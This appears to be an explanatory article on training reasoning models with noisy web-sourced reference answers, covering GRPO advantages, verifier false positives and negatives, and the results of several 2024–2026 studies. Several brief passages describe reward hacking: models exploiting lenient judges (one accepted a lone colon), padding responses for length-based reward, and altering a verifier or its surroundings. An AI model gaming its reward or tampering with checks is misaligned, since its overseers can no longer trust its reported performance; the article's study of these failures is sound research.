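# Silver supervision signals: training reasoning models on noisy but verifiable data

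## What silver supervision is and how it differs from a gold answer check

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems where a computer can check the model's response against a stored reference answer. The training signal is gold if people have checked the reference answers and developers treat them as correct. A silver signal is plentiful and also allows automatic checking, but its reference answers are wrong part of the time. The typical source is a question and answer from a web page that nobody has reviewed.

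Such data is verifiable only in the sense that a program can run the check and return a result. It is noisy because that result may be wrong, either because the web page had the wrong answer or because the program compared the two answers badly. The model then gets credit for a mistake, or no credit for correct work.

"Gold" describes how people produced the data and does not guarantee that the data is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checking errors, lists wrong reference solutions even in widely used benchmark collections.

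### Where the term comes from

The terms "gold" and "silver" come from language processing, where a "gold standard" corpus is a collection of texts that people have annotated by hand, for instance by marking every disease name. Because hand annotation is slow and expensive, Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2010), in *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, proposed a cheaper approximation, which they called a "silver standard corpus". They ran annotation programs from four research groups over 150,000 abstracts from the medical database Medline and kept the annotations on which at least two programs agreed. They then scored each program against the merged result with the F-measure, which combines the share of a program's annotations that are correct with the share of the correct annotations that it finds. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 for diseases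 and from 0.52 to 0.62 for genes and proteins, so the quality of the silver corpus probably varied a good deal by subject.

The same project's follow-up, *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011), reports that hand-made corpora reached a few thousand documents at most, while the silver corpus had 100,000 abstracts and more than 1.1 million annotations. Two systems that learned from the silver corpus beat all the others in an open competition. But the organisers had also scored the competition against the silver corpus, so the result showed that the two systems could reproduce the merged annotations, including their errors. By contrast, *TempEval-3* (2012), a competition on finding events and dates in text, gave participants 666,309 tokens of silver text for training, nearly six times the gold training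 text, but used only gold text for the evaluation.

Papers have never used "silver" uniformly. In *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (2017), a silver annotation is one that a person has corrected in at least one place, and untouched machine output is "bronze". In *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (2022), silver labels combine the judgements of a crowd, and gold labels come from two experts. *WikiNER-fr-gold* (Cao, Béchet and Marteau, 2024) uses the word for a machine-annotated corpus that nobody verified by hand, and *CroissantMiner* (2026) uses it for dataset descriptions that a language model wrote without human review. In all four papers, the silver set is larger and less trusted than another set that people have examined more closely.

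In February 2025, Yeo, Tong and colleagues extended the term "silver" to reasoning models in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Their gold data was the MATH training set, 7,500 mathematics problems with reliable answers. Their silver data was WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from the web with about 462,000 questions left after they removed near-duplicates. They considered the silver data promising, especially for questions outside mathematics.

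In the older work, a system learned to reproduce the silver label. A reasoning model can instead write its own response, which a program compares with the label. This comparison is a second possible source of error.

### How a model learns from a reference answer

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects questions with full written solutions and trains the model to reproduce each solution token by token. The solutions often come from a stronger model, called the teacher. SFT itself doesn't check whether the solutions are correct, so wrong ones affect training as much as right ones.

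Developers often add a check beforehand through rejection sampling. They sample several solutions to each question and discard those whose final answer does not match the reference answer. Yeo and colleagues did this for their gold data, with 32 to 256 samples per question in some experiments.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples responses, a verifier gives each a reward, usually 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models scored responses with a reward model trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function. For mathematics, the verifier is often rule-based, which means it extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules. For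 code, it runs tests. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether the response agrees with the reference answer.

The common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. (Yeo and colleagues used an older one, PPO, with the same kind of reward.) In GRPO the model writes a group of G responses to one question, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

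Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

Take a physics question. A stone falls from rest from a height of 20 metres; with gravity at 10 m/s² and no air resistance, how fast is it moving when it reaches the ground? The speed is the square root of 2 × 10 × 20, which is 20 m/s. Suppose the model writes four responses that end as follows:

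1. "20 m/s", which is correct.
2. "72 km/h", which is the same speed in other units and also correct.
3. "10 m/s", which is the average speed during the fall and wrong.
4. "400 m/s", which lacks the square root and is wrong.

A perfect verifier gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model becomes more likely to write the two correct responses and less likely to write the two wrong ones.

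Two properties of the formula matter for silver data. First, if all responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Second, a rewarded response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group earn the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard deviation shrinks when nearly all responses in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. If k of G responses earn the reward, the advantage of each is √((G − k)/k), which is 1 for two out of four, 1.73 for one out of four, and 3.87 for one out of sixteen. On a hard question, where correct responses are rare, a single wrong response that the verifier accepts is therefore reinforced especially strongly. Gupta and Joshi make the more general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier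 accepts.

### Where error enters

The reference answer can be wrong or incomplete. For example, if an equation has two solutions and the web page lists only one, a model that finds the other gets no reward.

The comparison can fail even when the reference is right. The program may extract the wrong part of the response or fail to match two equal expressions. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a checker that only matches text will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

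The falling stone example shows how the two faults combine. The right reference is "20 m/s", and the wrong one is "36 km/h", from a web page whose author calculated the average speed (10 m/s) and converted it. The sound comparison converts units, while the faulty one only matches text. The table gives the rewards and advantages for the four responses in the order above.

| | Comparison right (converts units) | Comparison wrong (matches text only) |
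|---|---|---|
| **Reference right (20 m/s)** | Rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. Advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. No error. | Rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. Advantages +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. The correct "72 km/h" goes unrewarded. |
| **Reference wrong (36 km/h)** | Rewards 0, 0, 1, 0. Advantages −0.58, −0.58, +1.73, −0.58. Both correct responses go unrewarded and the wrong "10 m/s" earns the reward. | Rewards 0, 0, 0, 0. All advantages 0. The wrong "10 m/s" is rightly unrewarded, by accident, and so are both correct responses. |

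Text matching against a correct reference does limited damage here. The model still learns to write "20 m/s", though it also learns to avoid other units. A wrong reference with a sound comparison is worse, because training reinforces confusing average speed with final speed and discourages both correct responses. When both the reference and the comparison are faulty, the errors cancel for "10 m/s". It equals the reference, but the program doesn't match them, so this wrong response correctly gets no reward, although the model learns nothing from the question as a whole.

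Faulty comparisons can also be too lenient. A model-based verifier might ignore the stored "36 km/h", solve the problem itself and accept "20 m/s". The comparison is wrong because the two speeds don't match, but the reward is right because the stored answer is wrong and "20 m/s" is correct. If the same verifier accepted "400 m/s", a wrong response would earn the reward.

Gold data removes the lower row of the table to the extent that the people who checked the answers were right, but it doesn't change the right-hand column. A gold answer check can therefore misjudge responses too, and part of the noise that researchers find in silver data comes from verifiers that would also err on gold data. Gupta and Joshi point out that noise can also enter when a model gains access to the verifier or its surroundings and alters them, but that can happen with any data.

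Errors enter the training data differently in SFT. Yeo and colleagues filtered the teacher's solutions to the MATH problems against the reference answers, but for each WebInstruct question they took a single solution from the teacher and did not check it. The errors in that data therefore come from the teacher, since the web page's answer is not used. If they had filtered those solutions too, the faults in the table would have affected the training data in a different way. Rejection sampling keeps a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and the model learns to copy it. A correct solution that the verifier rejects is only left out of the training set.

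When the verifier checks only the final answer, neither filtering nor RLVR catches bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. A solution to the stone problem that claimed "the speed equals the height" would arrive at 20 and pass. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. In most of the research, a response counts as correct if its final answer is correct.

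### Kinds of error

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it does not reward. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that are rewarded, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that are not. Theorists often combine the two rates in Youden's index, J, which is the share of correct responses rewarded minus the share of wrong responses rewarded.

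Error rates don't capture whether the errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Given whether a response is correct, a random error doesn't depend on the question or on anything else in the response. A verifier that reversed one in ten verdicts at random would make such errors, and its error rates would stay the same throughout training, whatever the model wrote. A systematic error recurs whenever the question or the response has a certain property. For example, the text-matching program rejects every correct answer in units other than the expected ones. A model can learn to write metres per second, which lowers the false negative rate during training even though the program hasn't changed.

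Systematic false positives are more dangerous because producing more of them raises the model's reward. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Frequency matters because RLVR scores only responses the model has sampled, so a loophole that never appears in those samples has no effect. Their survey includes language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

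Wrong reference answers don't fit neatly into this scheme. They count as systematic under the definition, because the same error recurs every time the model meets the question, but whether the model can exploit them depends on whether the errors share a pattern. If the wrong answers on the web have nothing in common, the model has no general rule to learn and could at most memorise them one by one. If many page authors make the same mistake, such as giving the average speed instead of the final speed, a model can learn the mistake as a method and earn rewards with it on new questions. A single error rate for a web dataset does not distinguish these two cases.

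### Why developers want silver data

Developers have applied RLVR mainly in mathematics and code, where answers are comparatively simple to check. Yeo and colleagues turned to the web because they saw too little high-quality, human-annotated data with gold answers to scale the method up. They add that building a good rule-based verifier takes a lot of labour, since somebody has to write rules and select suitable questions for each new field.

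*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much expert effort gold labels require in a related task, marking the passages in research papers that answer a query. The annotators were researchers in the field of the papers. They annotated 100 of 4,530 pairs of query and text, and conceded that for some queries only a specialist in the subfield could give a reliable verdict. A language model produced 23,235 usable silver examples. A small model trained on these reached an F-measure of 53.6 out of 100 on the human-annotated pairs, against 48.7 for the best large language model in the comparison. The test was small, but its labels were gold, so the result avoids the circularity of the 2011 competition.

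Gold answers also become harder to obtain as models take on harder problems. To certify an answer as gold, a person must be able to solve the problem or at least recognise a correct solution. Fewer people can do that for harder problems, and each verdict takes them longer. Egashira and colleagues similarly observe that accurate verification programs become harder to design as tasks grow more complex. Yeo and colleagues ask whether verification could have an equivalent of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of raw text. They name silver signals as one direction for research.

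To measure how often a silver signal is wrong, someone still has to compare a sample of it with trusted answers. This is difficult in the fields where gold answers are hardest to obtain.

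## The first direct comparison of silver and gold data

Yeo and colleagues tested their silver data in two experiments. In the first, they added web questions to supervised fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning on gold problems only. In the second, they used answers from the web as the reference answers in reinforcement learning. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, a general open model from Meta. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger open model from Alibaba's Qwen team that writes long chains of reasoning, trying several approaches and correcting itself.

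### Where the web questions came from

To build WebInstruct for *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected 100,000 exam questions from educational websites and trained a small classifier to find similar pages in Common Crawl, an archive of the web. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked out the most promising websites, which left 18 million documents. Qwen-72B, an open language model, found roughly 5 million question-answer pairs in about 30% of these documents.

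Many of the answers had no explanation. Two language models therefore rewrote the pairs and filled in reasoning that led to the given answer, which brought the total to 10 million. This step could add a derivation to a wrong answer from a web page. Yue and colleagues also removed pages that shared ten consecutive words with their own test questions. Those tests included MATH, TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro, which Yeo and colleagues later used, so word-for-word copies of test questions probably explain little of the results below.

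Nobody checked the answers one by one, and the estimates of their quality conflict. Yue and colleagues asked annotators to compare 50 rewritten pairs with the originals. The rewriting had improved 78% of them and introduced new errors in 10%, and the team concluded that the dataset was generally accurate. But this comparison mainly measures what the rewriting changed. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) reports that over 50% of the answers in a sample of 50,000 were wrong, but also that GPT-4o judged about 56% of them correct, which would leave 44% wrong. GPT-4o makes mistakes, and it assessed whole solutions, so the share of wrong final answers may be lower. The safest reading seems to be that a large minority of the answers are wrong.

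Wang and colleagues report that about 65% of WebInstruct is mathematics, 10% business, 8% physics, 4% chemistry and 4% humanities. MATH contains only mathematics.

### Web questions in supervised fine-tuning

In the first experiment, Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the teacher's checked solutions to MATH problems, on its unchecked solutions to a wider range of web questions, or on an even mixture of the two. The sets probably also differed in the number of solutions per question, since the MATH-only model has the same scores as a model elsewhere in the paper that was trained on about 200,000 solutions, or some 27 per problem.

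All three models then went through the same reinforcement learning on MATH, with a rule-based verifier. The team measured accuracy on four tests, averaged over at least four random seeds:

- MATH-500 has 500 problems from the same source as the gold training data.
- AIME 2024 has the 30 problems of a harder mathematics competition.
- TheoremQA has 800 questions that apply theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering, computing and finance.
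- MMLU-Pro-1k has 1,000 questions from exams and textbooks in 14 subject areas, including law, biology and business.

| Questions in fine-tuning | Stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% MATH | SFT | 54.1 | 3.5 | 21.8 | 32.0 | 27.9 |
| | SFT, then RLVR on MATH | 59.4 | 4.0 | 25.2 | 34.6 | 30.8 |
| 100% WebInstruct | SFT | 41.2 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 | 26.3 |
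| | SFT, then RLVR on MATH | 44.6 | 1.9 | 22.5 | 43.3 | 28.1 |
| Half MATH, half WebInstruct | SFT | 53.6 | 4.4 | 23.5 | 41.7 | 30.8 |
| | SFT, then RLVR on MATH | 57.3 | 3.8 | 25.1 | 42.0 | 32.1 |

The mixture has the highest average after reinforcement learning, 32.1 against 30.8 for MATH alone and 28.1 for web questions alone. Its whole advantage over MATH alone comes from MMLU-Pro-1k, where it scores 42.0 against 34.6. It scores lower on MATH-500, 57.3 against 59.4, and about the same on the other two tests. Without MMLU-Pro-1k, MATH alone would have the higher average, 29.5 against 28.7, so a different choice of tests could reverse the order.

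The 7.4-point gain on MMLU-Pro-1k is too large to be chance. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 40%, the standard error of a score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The loss on MATH-500 is less certain, because the standard error for 500 questions is about 2.2 points.

Yeo and colleagues count MMLU-Pro-1k as an out-of-domain test, which is fair for a model trained only on MATH. But WebInstruct started from exam questions in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro draws on exams too, so the test is much closer to the silver data than to the gold. The result supports the modest conclusion that training on more subjects improves performance across more subjects, even if nobody has checked the solutions.

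The team had added web questions partly because variety might help the model explore during reinforcement learning. The table gives this idea little support. Reinforcement learning raised the average by 2.9 points after training on MATH alone, by 1.8 after web questions alone and by 1.3 after the mixture. But the reinforcement learning used only MATH problems, so the model had little opportunity to build on the other subjects.

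### The filter for short answers

The second experiment used the web answers as reference answers. A rule-based verifier can't compare a response with a paragraph of explanation, so Yeo and colleagues first gave each question and its web solution to a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and asked for a short, easily checked final answer, such as a mathematical expression or "True" or "False". They told the model to leave the field empty if the question had no short answer.

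The teacher then attempted each of the 462,000 questions twice, and the team dropped a question if neither attempt matched the extracted answer. About 115,000 questions remained, a quarter of the total, with about 189,000 matching solutions. These figures imply that the teacher matched the answer twice on roughly 74,000 questions and once on roughly 41,000. Since two matches were more common than one, bad luck on questions the teacher could usually answer probably explains only a minority of the rejections.

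In case studies, the team found two reasons why questions dropped out. Many had no short answer that the rules could process, and some were too hard for the teacher. A third reason follows from the method, because a teacher that solves a problem correctly will disagree with a wrong reference answer. If a web page gave 36 km/h for the falling stone and the teacher correctly answered 20 m/s, the filter would remove the question, as it should. But it would also remove a question if the page were right and the teacher wrong, and the case studies don't show how common each situation was.

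Rejection sampling is known to drop hard questions. *DART-Math* (2024) found that more than half of the hardest MATH problems were missing from a training set that other researchers had built this way. It also found that, with enough attempts, a model could reach the correct answer to over 99% of MATH-500 problems. Allowing more than two attempts per question might therefore have kept many hard web questions. But when reference answers are unreliable, each extra attempt also gives the teacher another chance to match a wrong one.

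Some wrong references will still have passed the filter, because it keeps a question if the teacher makes the same mistake as the web page. These questions are bad for reinforcement learning because they reward an error that a strong model is prone to make. A match is especially weak evidence that the reference is correct when the answer is short and has few alternatives. On a true-or-false question, a teacher guessing at random would have a 75% chance of matching a wrong reference at least once in two attempts.

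### Rules and model judges on web answers

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the teacher's solutions to the filtered questions. They then ran reinforcement learning on the resulting model in four versions, pairing either the full or the filtered question set with either a rule-based or a model-based verifier. The model-based verifier, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, read the last 20 lines of the response and the full web solution, and judged whether the final answer was correct. Each run used 30,000 questions with four responses per question, for a total of 120,000 responses. The gold baseline used the same total, making four passes over 7,500 problems with four responses per problem in each pass.

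The team later changed the two filtered runs for the paper's conference version, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which uses the first author's Chinese name. For those runs, they used all 115,000 filtered questions with eight responses each and doubled the model's learning rate. They did not change the unfiltered runs. The table's last column is the plain average of the four tests.

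| Run | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (SFT on filtered web questions) | 46.6 | 1.0 | 23.0 | 28.3 | 24.7 |
| Unfiltered, rule-based | 45.4 | 3.3 | 25.9 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| Unfiltered, model-based | 47.9 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 29.5 |
| Filtered, rule-based | 48.6 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 41.4 | 30.4 |
| Filtered, model-based | 47.9 | 3.8 | 26.9 | 41.4 | 30.0 |
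| Filtered, rule-based, longer training | 49.3 | 2.7 | 27.8 | 43.5 | 30.8 |
| Filtered, model-based, longer training | 47.7 | 2.3 | 26.4 | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| Gold baseline (SFT and RLVR on MATH) | 59.4 | 4.0 | 25.2 | 34.6 | 30.8 |

Training with a rule-based verifier on unfiltered questions gave the worst results and left the model with a lower MATH-500 score than it started with. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the verifier accepted too few responses to questions with free-form answers. If a question asks for an explanation, a rule-based verifier will reject nearly every correct response.

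The design of the reward probably made these false negatives more harmful. Yeo and colleagues did not use rewards of 1 and 0. Their reward also depended on the length L of the response relative to the maximum length L_max:

accepted response: 1 + ½(1 + cos(πL/L_max))

rejected response: −5(1 + cos(πL/L_max))

The reward for an accepted response falls from 2 if it is very short to 1 if it is very long. The reward for a rejected response rises from −10 if it is very short to nearly 0 if it is very long, but a response that hits the length limit gets −10. At half the maximum length, an accepted response gets +1.5 and a rejected one gets −5. If the rules never recognise a correct answer to a question, only length and a separate penalty for repetition affect the reward, and training pushes the model towards longer responses regardless of content. In experiments on MATH, the team had seen that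 this pressure grew when the verifier accepted few responses and that the model then padded its reasoning with repetition, so they added the repetition penalty.

The filter solved much of this problem because it used the same rule-based program as the reward, so every question it kept had an answer that the program had already matched at least once. In the original experiment, the rule-based runs gained 6.3 points from the filter on MMLU-Pro-1k, 3.2 on MATH-500 and 2.2 on TheoremQA, while the runs with the model-based verifier gained 1.0, 0 and 0.7. If wrong reference answers were the main problem, the model-based runs should have improved more when the filter removed them, unless that verifier was already overruling wrong references or the loss of hard questions cancelled the benefit. The simplest explanation is that the filter helped mostly by reducing errors in comparing answers, and less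 by removing wrong reference answers.

Yang and colleagues report that the model-based verifier led to higher training accuracy on unfiltered questions. This does not necessarily mean that the verifier judged answers more accurately, because training accuracy is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and a lenient verifier also raises it. The same paper describes model-based verifiers as vulnerable to exploitation.

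The original paper concluded that rules worked best on filtered questions. They beat the model-based verifier by 0.7 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on TheoremQA and tied with it on MMLU-Pro-1k, but these margins are all smaller than the standard error of a single score. Training settings alone can change scores by more than this. In another of the team's experiments with MATH data, changing how much of the preceding response the repetition penalty covered raised the MMLU-Pro-1k score from 33.3 to 36.5. After the longer training, the rules were ahead on all four tests by 0.4 to 1.6 points, which makes a small advantage more plausible. The conference version has a more carefully worded conclusion, which recommends rules for filtered questions and a model-based verifier for unfiltered ones. *General-Reasoner* (2025), a later project with web questions, trained a language model as a verifier to replace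 the rules.

### Coverage and reward quality

Yeo and colleagues stress that silver data beats the gold baseline outside mathematics. The run with rule-based verification on filtered questions scored 6.8 points more than the baseline on MMLU-Pro-1k and 2.9 more on TheoremQA, but it scored only 48.6 on MATH-500, compared with the baseline's 59.4. Its average over the four tests was slightly below the baseline's, and the run with longer training matched the baseline after more than seven times as many responses.

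The comparison also mixes the effect of the rewards with that of the earlier fine-tuning. The gold baseline started reinforcement learning at 54.1 on MATH-500 and the silver runs started at 46.6, so 7.5 points of the 10.8-point gap existed before reinforcement learning began. None of the gold runs in either table started from the same model as a silver run.

The MMLU-Pro-1k scores make it especially hard to attribute the advantage of silver data to the rewards, because exposure to many subjects could explain most of it, regardless of reward quality. Fine-tuning on unfiltered web questions gave 41.1 without using any web answers. Fine-tuning on the filtered questions gave only 28.3, less than MATH alone, and reinforcement learning with web rewards then raised this to 41.4. The filter had removed three quarters of the questions, including those in subjects that rarely have short answers, and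 silver reinforcement learning may largely have made up for that loss. The model fine-tuned on unfiltered web questions and then trained on gold MATH problems reached 43.3, practically the same as the best silver run after longer training (43.5). Even rule-based rewards on unfiltered questions, despite their false negatives, matched the gold baseline on this test.

The TheoremQA results are better evidence that the rewards themselves helped. The model trained with rule-based rewards on filtered questions scored 28.1, while no model in the fine-tuning experiment scored above 25.2. Fine-tuning on web questions alone also gave no gain over MATH. But the margin is still modest. A model trained only on MATH scored 26.0 with different repetition penalty settings, and the standard error on 800 questions is about 1.6 points.

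AIME 2024 can't settle any of these questions. Its scores in the two tables are all between 0.8 and 4.4, and each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on this test varied by up to 15 percentage points with the random seed alone. Yeo and colleagues reduced that variation by sampling 16 responses per problem, but the difference between 3.3 and 3.8 is still only two or three responses out of 480.

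All the silver results come from one base model, and the choice of model can matter as much as the data. The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning with gold MATH data only. It scored 40.6 on MMLU-Pro-1k, close to Llama-3.1-8B's score with the help of web questions.

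## Larger training runs on questions and answers from the web

Yeo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one 8-billion-parameter model on web answers. The *General-Reasoner* team later recovered the original answers for the same collection, WebInstruct, and trained four models on them. Other groups reused that dataset or built their own from web pages, textbooks and model-written questions.

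Large training runs on web data can show that a whole recipe improves a model, but not how much the remaining wrong answers harm it. To measure that harm, a team would have to correct the answers and train again on the same questions, which developers seldom do. The most useful evidence therefore comes from ablations, in which a team changes one part of the recipe and keeps the rest.

### How General-Reasoner filtered its answers

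The team traced about 5 million WebInstruct entries to their source web pages to recover the original answers. They dropped questions without a clearly human-written answer, then used Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model, to select about 1 million questions with short, checkable answers. Because mathematics was overrepresented, they also removed mathematics problems below university level.

For the last filter, a second Google model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, attempted each question eight times. The team dropped questions the model got wrong every time, which suggested a crawling error or an incomplete question, and questions it got right every time, which were too easy. About 230,000 questions remained, and the team named the dataset WebInstruct-verified.

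The filter removes a question with a wrong reference answer only if none of Gemini's attempts match that answer. Suppose a page gives 36 km/h for the falling stone and Gemini makes the same mistake in one attempt out of ten. The chance of at least one match in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the question would probably stay in the dataset. With the two attempts that Yeo and colleagues allowed, the chance would be 19%.

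The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, starting from a small Qwen mathematics model and using Gemini's candidate answers and Gemini's verdicts on them as training data. The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the final answer from the response, writes a short comparison and ends with "true" or "false". It is much cheaper to run than Gemini, but its training data included Gemini's wrong verdicts as well as the correct ones.

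### What the models gained

The team applied GRPO to four Qwen base models without fine-tuning them first. An accepted answer received a reward of 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differed from that of the reference answer. A response with no recognisable final answer received −0.5. The table shows accuracy before and after training. SuperGPQA is a test of graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines, and the last column shows the average over seven mathematics tests.

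| Base model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 → 62.8 | 25.4 → 32.5 | 40.3 → 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 → 58.9 | 26.7 → 34.2 | 34.7 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.3 → 66.6 | 30.7 → 39.5 | 37.0 → 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.2 → 70.3 | 36.5 → 39.9 | 49.9 → 58.8 |

These gains are large, but a base model also improves just by learning to follow instructions and state its answer clearly. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.0, 30.7 and 46.3 on the same tests, only 2 to 4 points below General-Reasoner. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained from the same 7B base model with a focus on mathematics, scored 59.4 on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than General-Reasoner, and 32.8 on SuperGPQA. Evidently, a model can improve on a broad test without training on web answers in many subjects.

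An ablation of the data supports the same conclusion. When the team trained the 7B model only on mathematics questions, it scored 56.9 on MMLU-Pro, a gain of 9.2 points, compared with 11.2 from the full dataset. On SuperGPQA, it gained only 3.1 points, compared with 7.5 from the full dataset. The 14B model showed a similar pattern, and the full dataset also raised its mathematics average to 53.9, compared with 48.6 from mathematics alone. The other subjects therefore helped, most clearly on SuperGPQA. But both versions used web answers, so the comparison tests the effect of the range of subjects, not the quality of the labels.

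The team also replaced the trained verifier with a rule-based one and trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with each. The model scored 60.1 on MMLU-Pro with the trained verifier and 58.1 with the rule-based one, and the trained verifier gave a 0.4-point advantage on both SuperGPQA and mathematics. The small difference is surprising, because the rule-based verifier accepted only 22% of the answers that Gemini marked as correct, while the trained verifier accepted 79%. Evidently, many false negatives did little harm to training, at least over a short run. The gap might have widened with more training, since progress on MMLU-Pro with the rule-based verifier levelled off after about 60 steps.

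### Stricter filtering of the same dataset

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used WebInstruct-verified as the science part of Guru, a six-domain training collection. They kept only 3,600 of the 232,000 questions in WebInstruct-verified. They first removed duplicates and unsuitable questions, which left 31,700. A weak and a strong Qwen model then attempted each of these 16 times.

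Cheng and colleagues discarded questions that the weak model nearly always solved and questions that the strong model never solved. They also discarded any question that the weak model solved more often than the strong one. They found that this often happened because the reference answer was wrong, and they suspect the weak model had memorised that answer in earlier training. They kept a science question only if the strong model's success rate was also at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's.

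Under this last rule, a wrong reference answer stays in the dataset only if the strong model gives the same wrong answer in at least half of its attempts. For WebInstruct-verified, one match in eight attempts was enough. The stricter rule also removes many correct answers, so the 98% of questions removed is not an estimate of the error rate.

Guru-7B scored 40.8 on GPQA-Diamond, a small test of graduate-level science, and 31.8 on SuperGPQA. In the same evaluation, General-Reasoner-7B scored 38.6 and 30.6. These differences could be due to chance, so Guru-7B, trained on 3,600 strictly filtered science questions, did about as well as General-Reasoner-7B, trained on 230,000 loosely filtered questions. But Guru-7B was also trained on some 88,000 questions from other domains, and Cheng and colleagues found that such training raises science scores too. They also cite findings that Qwen models can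 improve with random or wrong rewards, so any success with Qwen is weaker evidence of the quality of the answers.

On mathematics, Cheng and colleagues compared filtered with unfiltered data. Filtering raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 82.3 to 73.1. The filter removed both easy and suspect questions, so the gain in mathematics could have come entirely from training on harder questions.

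### Comparing sources of answers

NVIDIA's researchers compared several data sources under one training recipe. One was *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2.8 million questions that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated from web documents. The model also generated reference answers for the 82% of questions it classified as answerable from the document. Yuan and colleagues concede that these answers may contain some noise.

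In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on each source separately for 250 steps, with a reward based on exact matching. The "general" column below is the unweighted average of their five tests outside mathematics.

| Training source | Where the reference answers came from | General | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| MATH | Gold answers | 37.4 | 78.4 |
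| CrossThink-Math | One Qwen mathematics model | 32.7 | 77.2 |
| NuminaMath | Mostly competitions and school exams | 48.0 | 76.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | Llama, from web documents | 40.5 | 68.6 |
| CrossThink-QA | Majority vote of a reasoning model, or models reading textbooks | 46.1 | 54.2 |
| MMLU training set | Human-written multiple-choice exams | 43.3 | 22.0 |

Training on gold answers and training on a single model's answers led to nearly the same score on MATH-500, even though MATH-500 comes from the same source as the gold data. Training on the human-written exam questions more than halved that score. Subject and format seem to matter more than who wrote the answers, although each row is one short run with different questions.

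The team then trained on mixtures of general questions and mathematics. Two parts general questions to one part mathematics gave the best average on the five general tests, 52.8. Training on mathematics alone gave 51.2, higher than the 49.2 from general questions alone.

Changing the answer format removed most of the gap, which suggests that wrong answers were not the main cause. The general questions were mainly multiple choice, and the model originally had to reproduce both the letter and the text of the correct option. Exact matching rejected the right option if the wording differed slightly. When the team asked for the letter alone, the average on the general tests rose from 49.2 to 51.0. The questions and correct options had not changed, so the improvement probably came from fewer matching errors.

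A further experiment removed every general question that the 7B model could answer and trained a 32B model on the rest. The average over all seven tests rose from 65.8 to 68.0. This filter should increase the share of wrong reference answers, because a question with a wrong reference stays in the data even when the 7B model answers it correctly. The benefit of harder questions apparently outweighed any harm.

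### Does filtering help fine-tuning?

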